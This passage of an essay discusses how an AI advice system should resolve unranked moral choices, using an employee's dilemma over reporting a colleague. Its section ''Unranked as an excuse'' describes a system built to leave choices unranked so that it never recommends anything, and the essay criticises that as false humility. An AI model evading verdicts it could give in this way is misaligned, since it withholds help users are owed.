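| Disclosed default | urgent or minor choices, and actions that people can undo | pushes all users the same way |
| Random pick | minor choices, or many similar cases | users repeat the query until they like the answer |
| Question | a user who is available and can settle the matter | an invented answer |
| Handover | serious or irreversible choices that can wait | delay, or decisions by overworked people |

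Using a default is fast and gives similar cases the same answer. But if a developer sets care's weight at 0.4 for everyone, the system will tell every employee in this position to talk to her friend, even though reporting may be just as reasonable. Telling users about the default lets them reject it, but many will probably follow it.

A random pick avoids steering everyone toward the same option, and Wang adds that it is quick, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer. However, two employees with identical problems may get opposite advice. A user who asks three times also has a 75 percent chance of seeing both answers if the system flips a fair coin each time. The system would have to store its first pick and tell the user it was random.

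Handover takes people's time. Suppose a company's system handles 1,000 cases a day and leaves 30 percent of them open. If a person needs ten minutes for each open case, that is 50 hours of work a day, and people under that pressure may approve whatever option appears first. Asking a question takes less time if one reply settles the case, so it makes sense for the system to try a useful question before handing the case over.

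Reversibility matters as much as speed. The employee can talk to her friend or ask for advice today and still report next week, but she can't withdraw a report once the company has acted on it. If she must act now, Advice is a sensible default because it never scores far below the best option and it leaves both Report and Talk open. But if the scores already include the benefit of keeping options open, the system should not count that benefit again when it picks a default.

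If the system hands the choice back and the employee never decides, the result is Silence, the only option that every method in the comparison table rules out. The system should therefore give her a deadline when it hands over the choice, along with what she could do if she is still unsure by then.

### "Unranked" as an excuse

A developer who wants to avoid complaints has an incentive to leave too many pairs unranked, because nobody can accuse a system of recommending the wrong option if it never recommends one. The developer only has to widen the range of allowed weights. If care's weight may be anything from 0.2 to 0.65, Report no longer ranks above Silence, and the system ranks two of the six pairs instead of three. The employee may see this as humility about a difficult question.

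Wang argues that we would distrust an agent who never found a choice hard. An adviser who finds nearly every choice hard deserves no more trust, and developers can avoid building one by fixing the range of weights before they see the cases and by testing the system on clear cases as well as hard ones.

Each verdict can also include the judgments the system was able to make. In the employee's case, these are that talking is better than saying nothing whatever weight care is given, that reporting does better on honesty and fairness while talking does better on care, and that the choice between reporting and talking changes when care's weight passes 0.375. If the system can't identify what it has ruled out or what would change the result, the employee has no reason to believe that the choice is hard.
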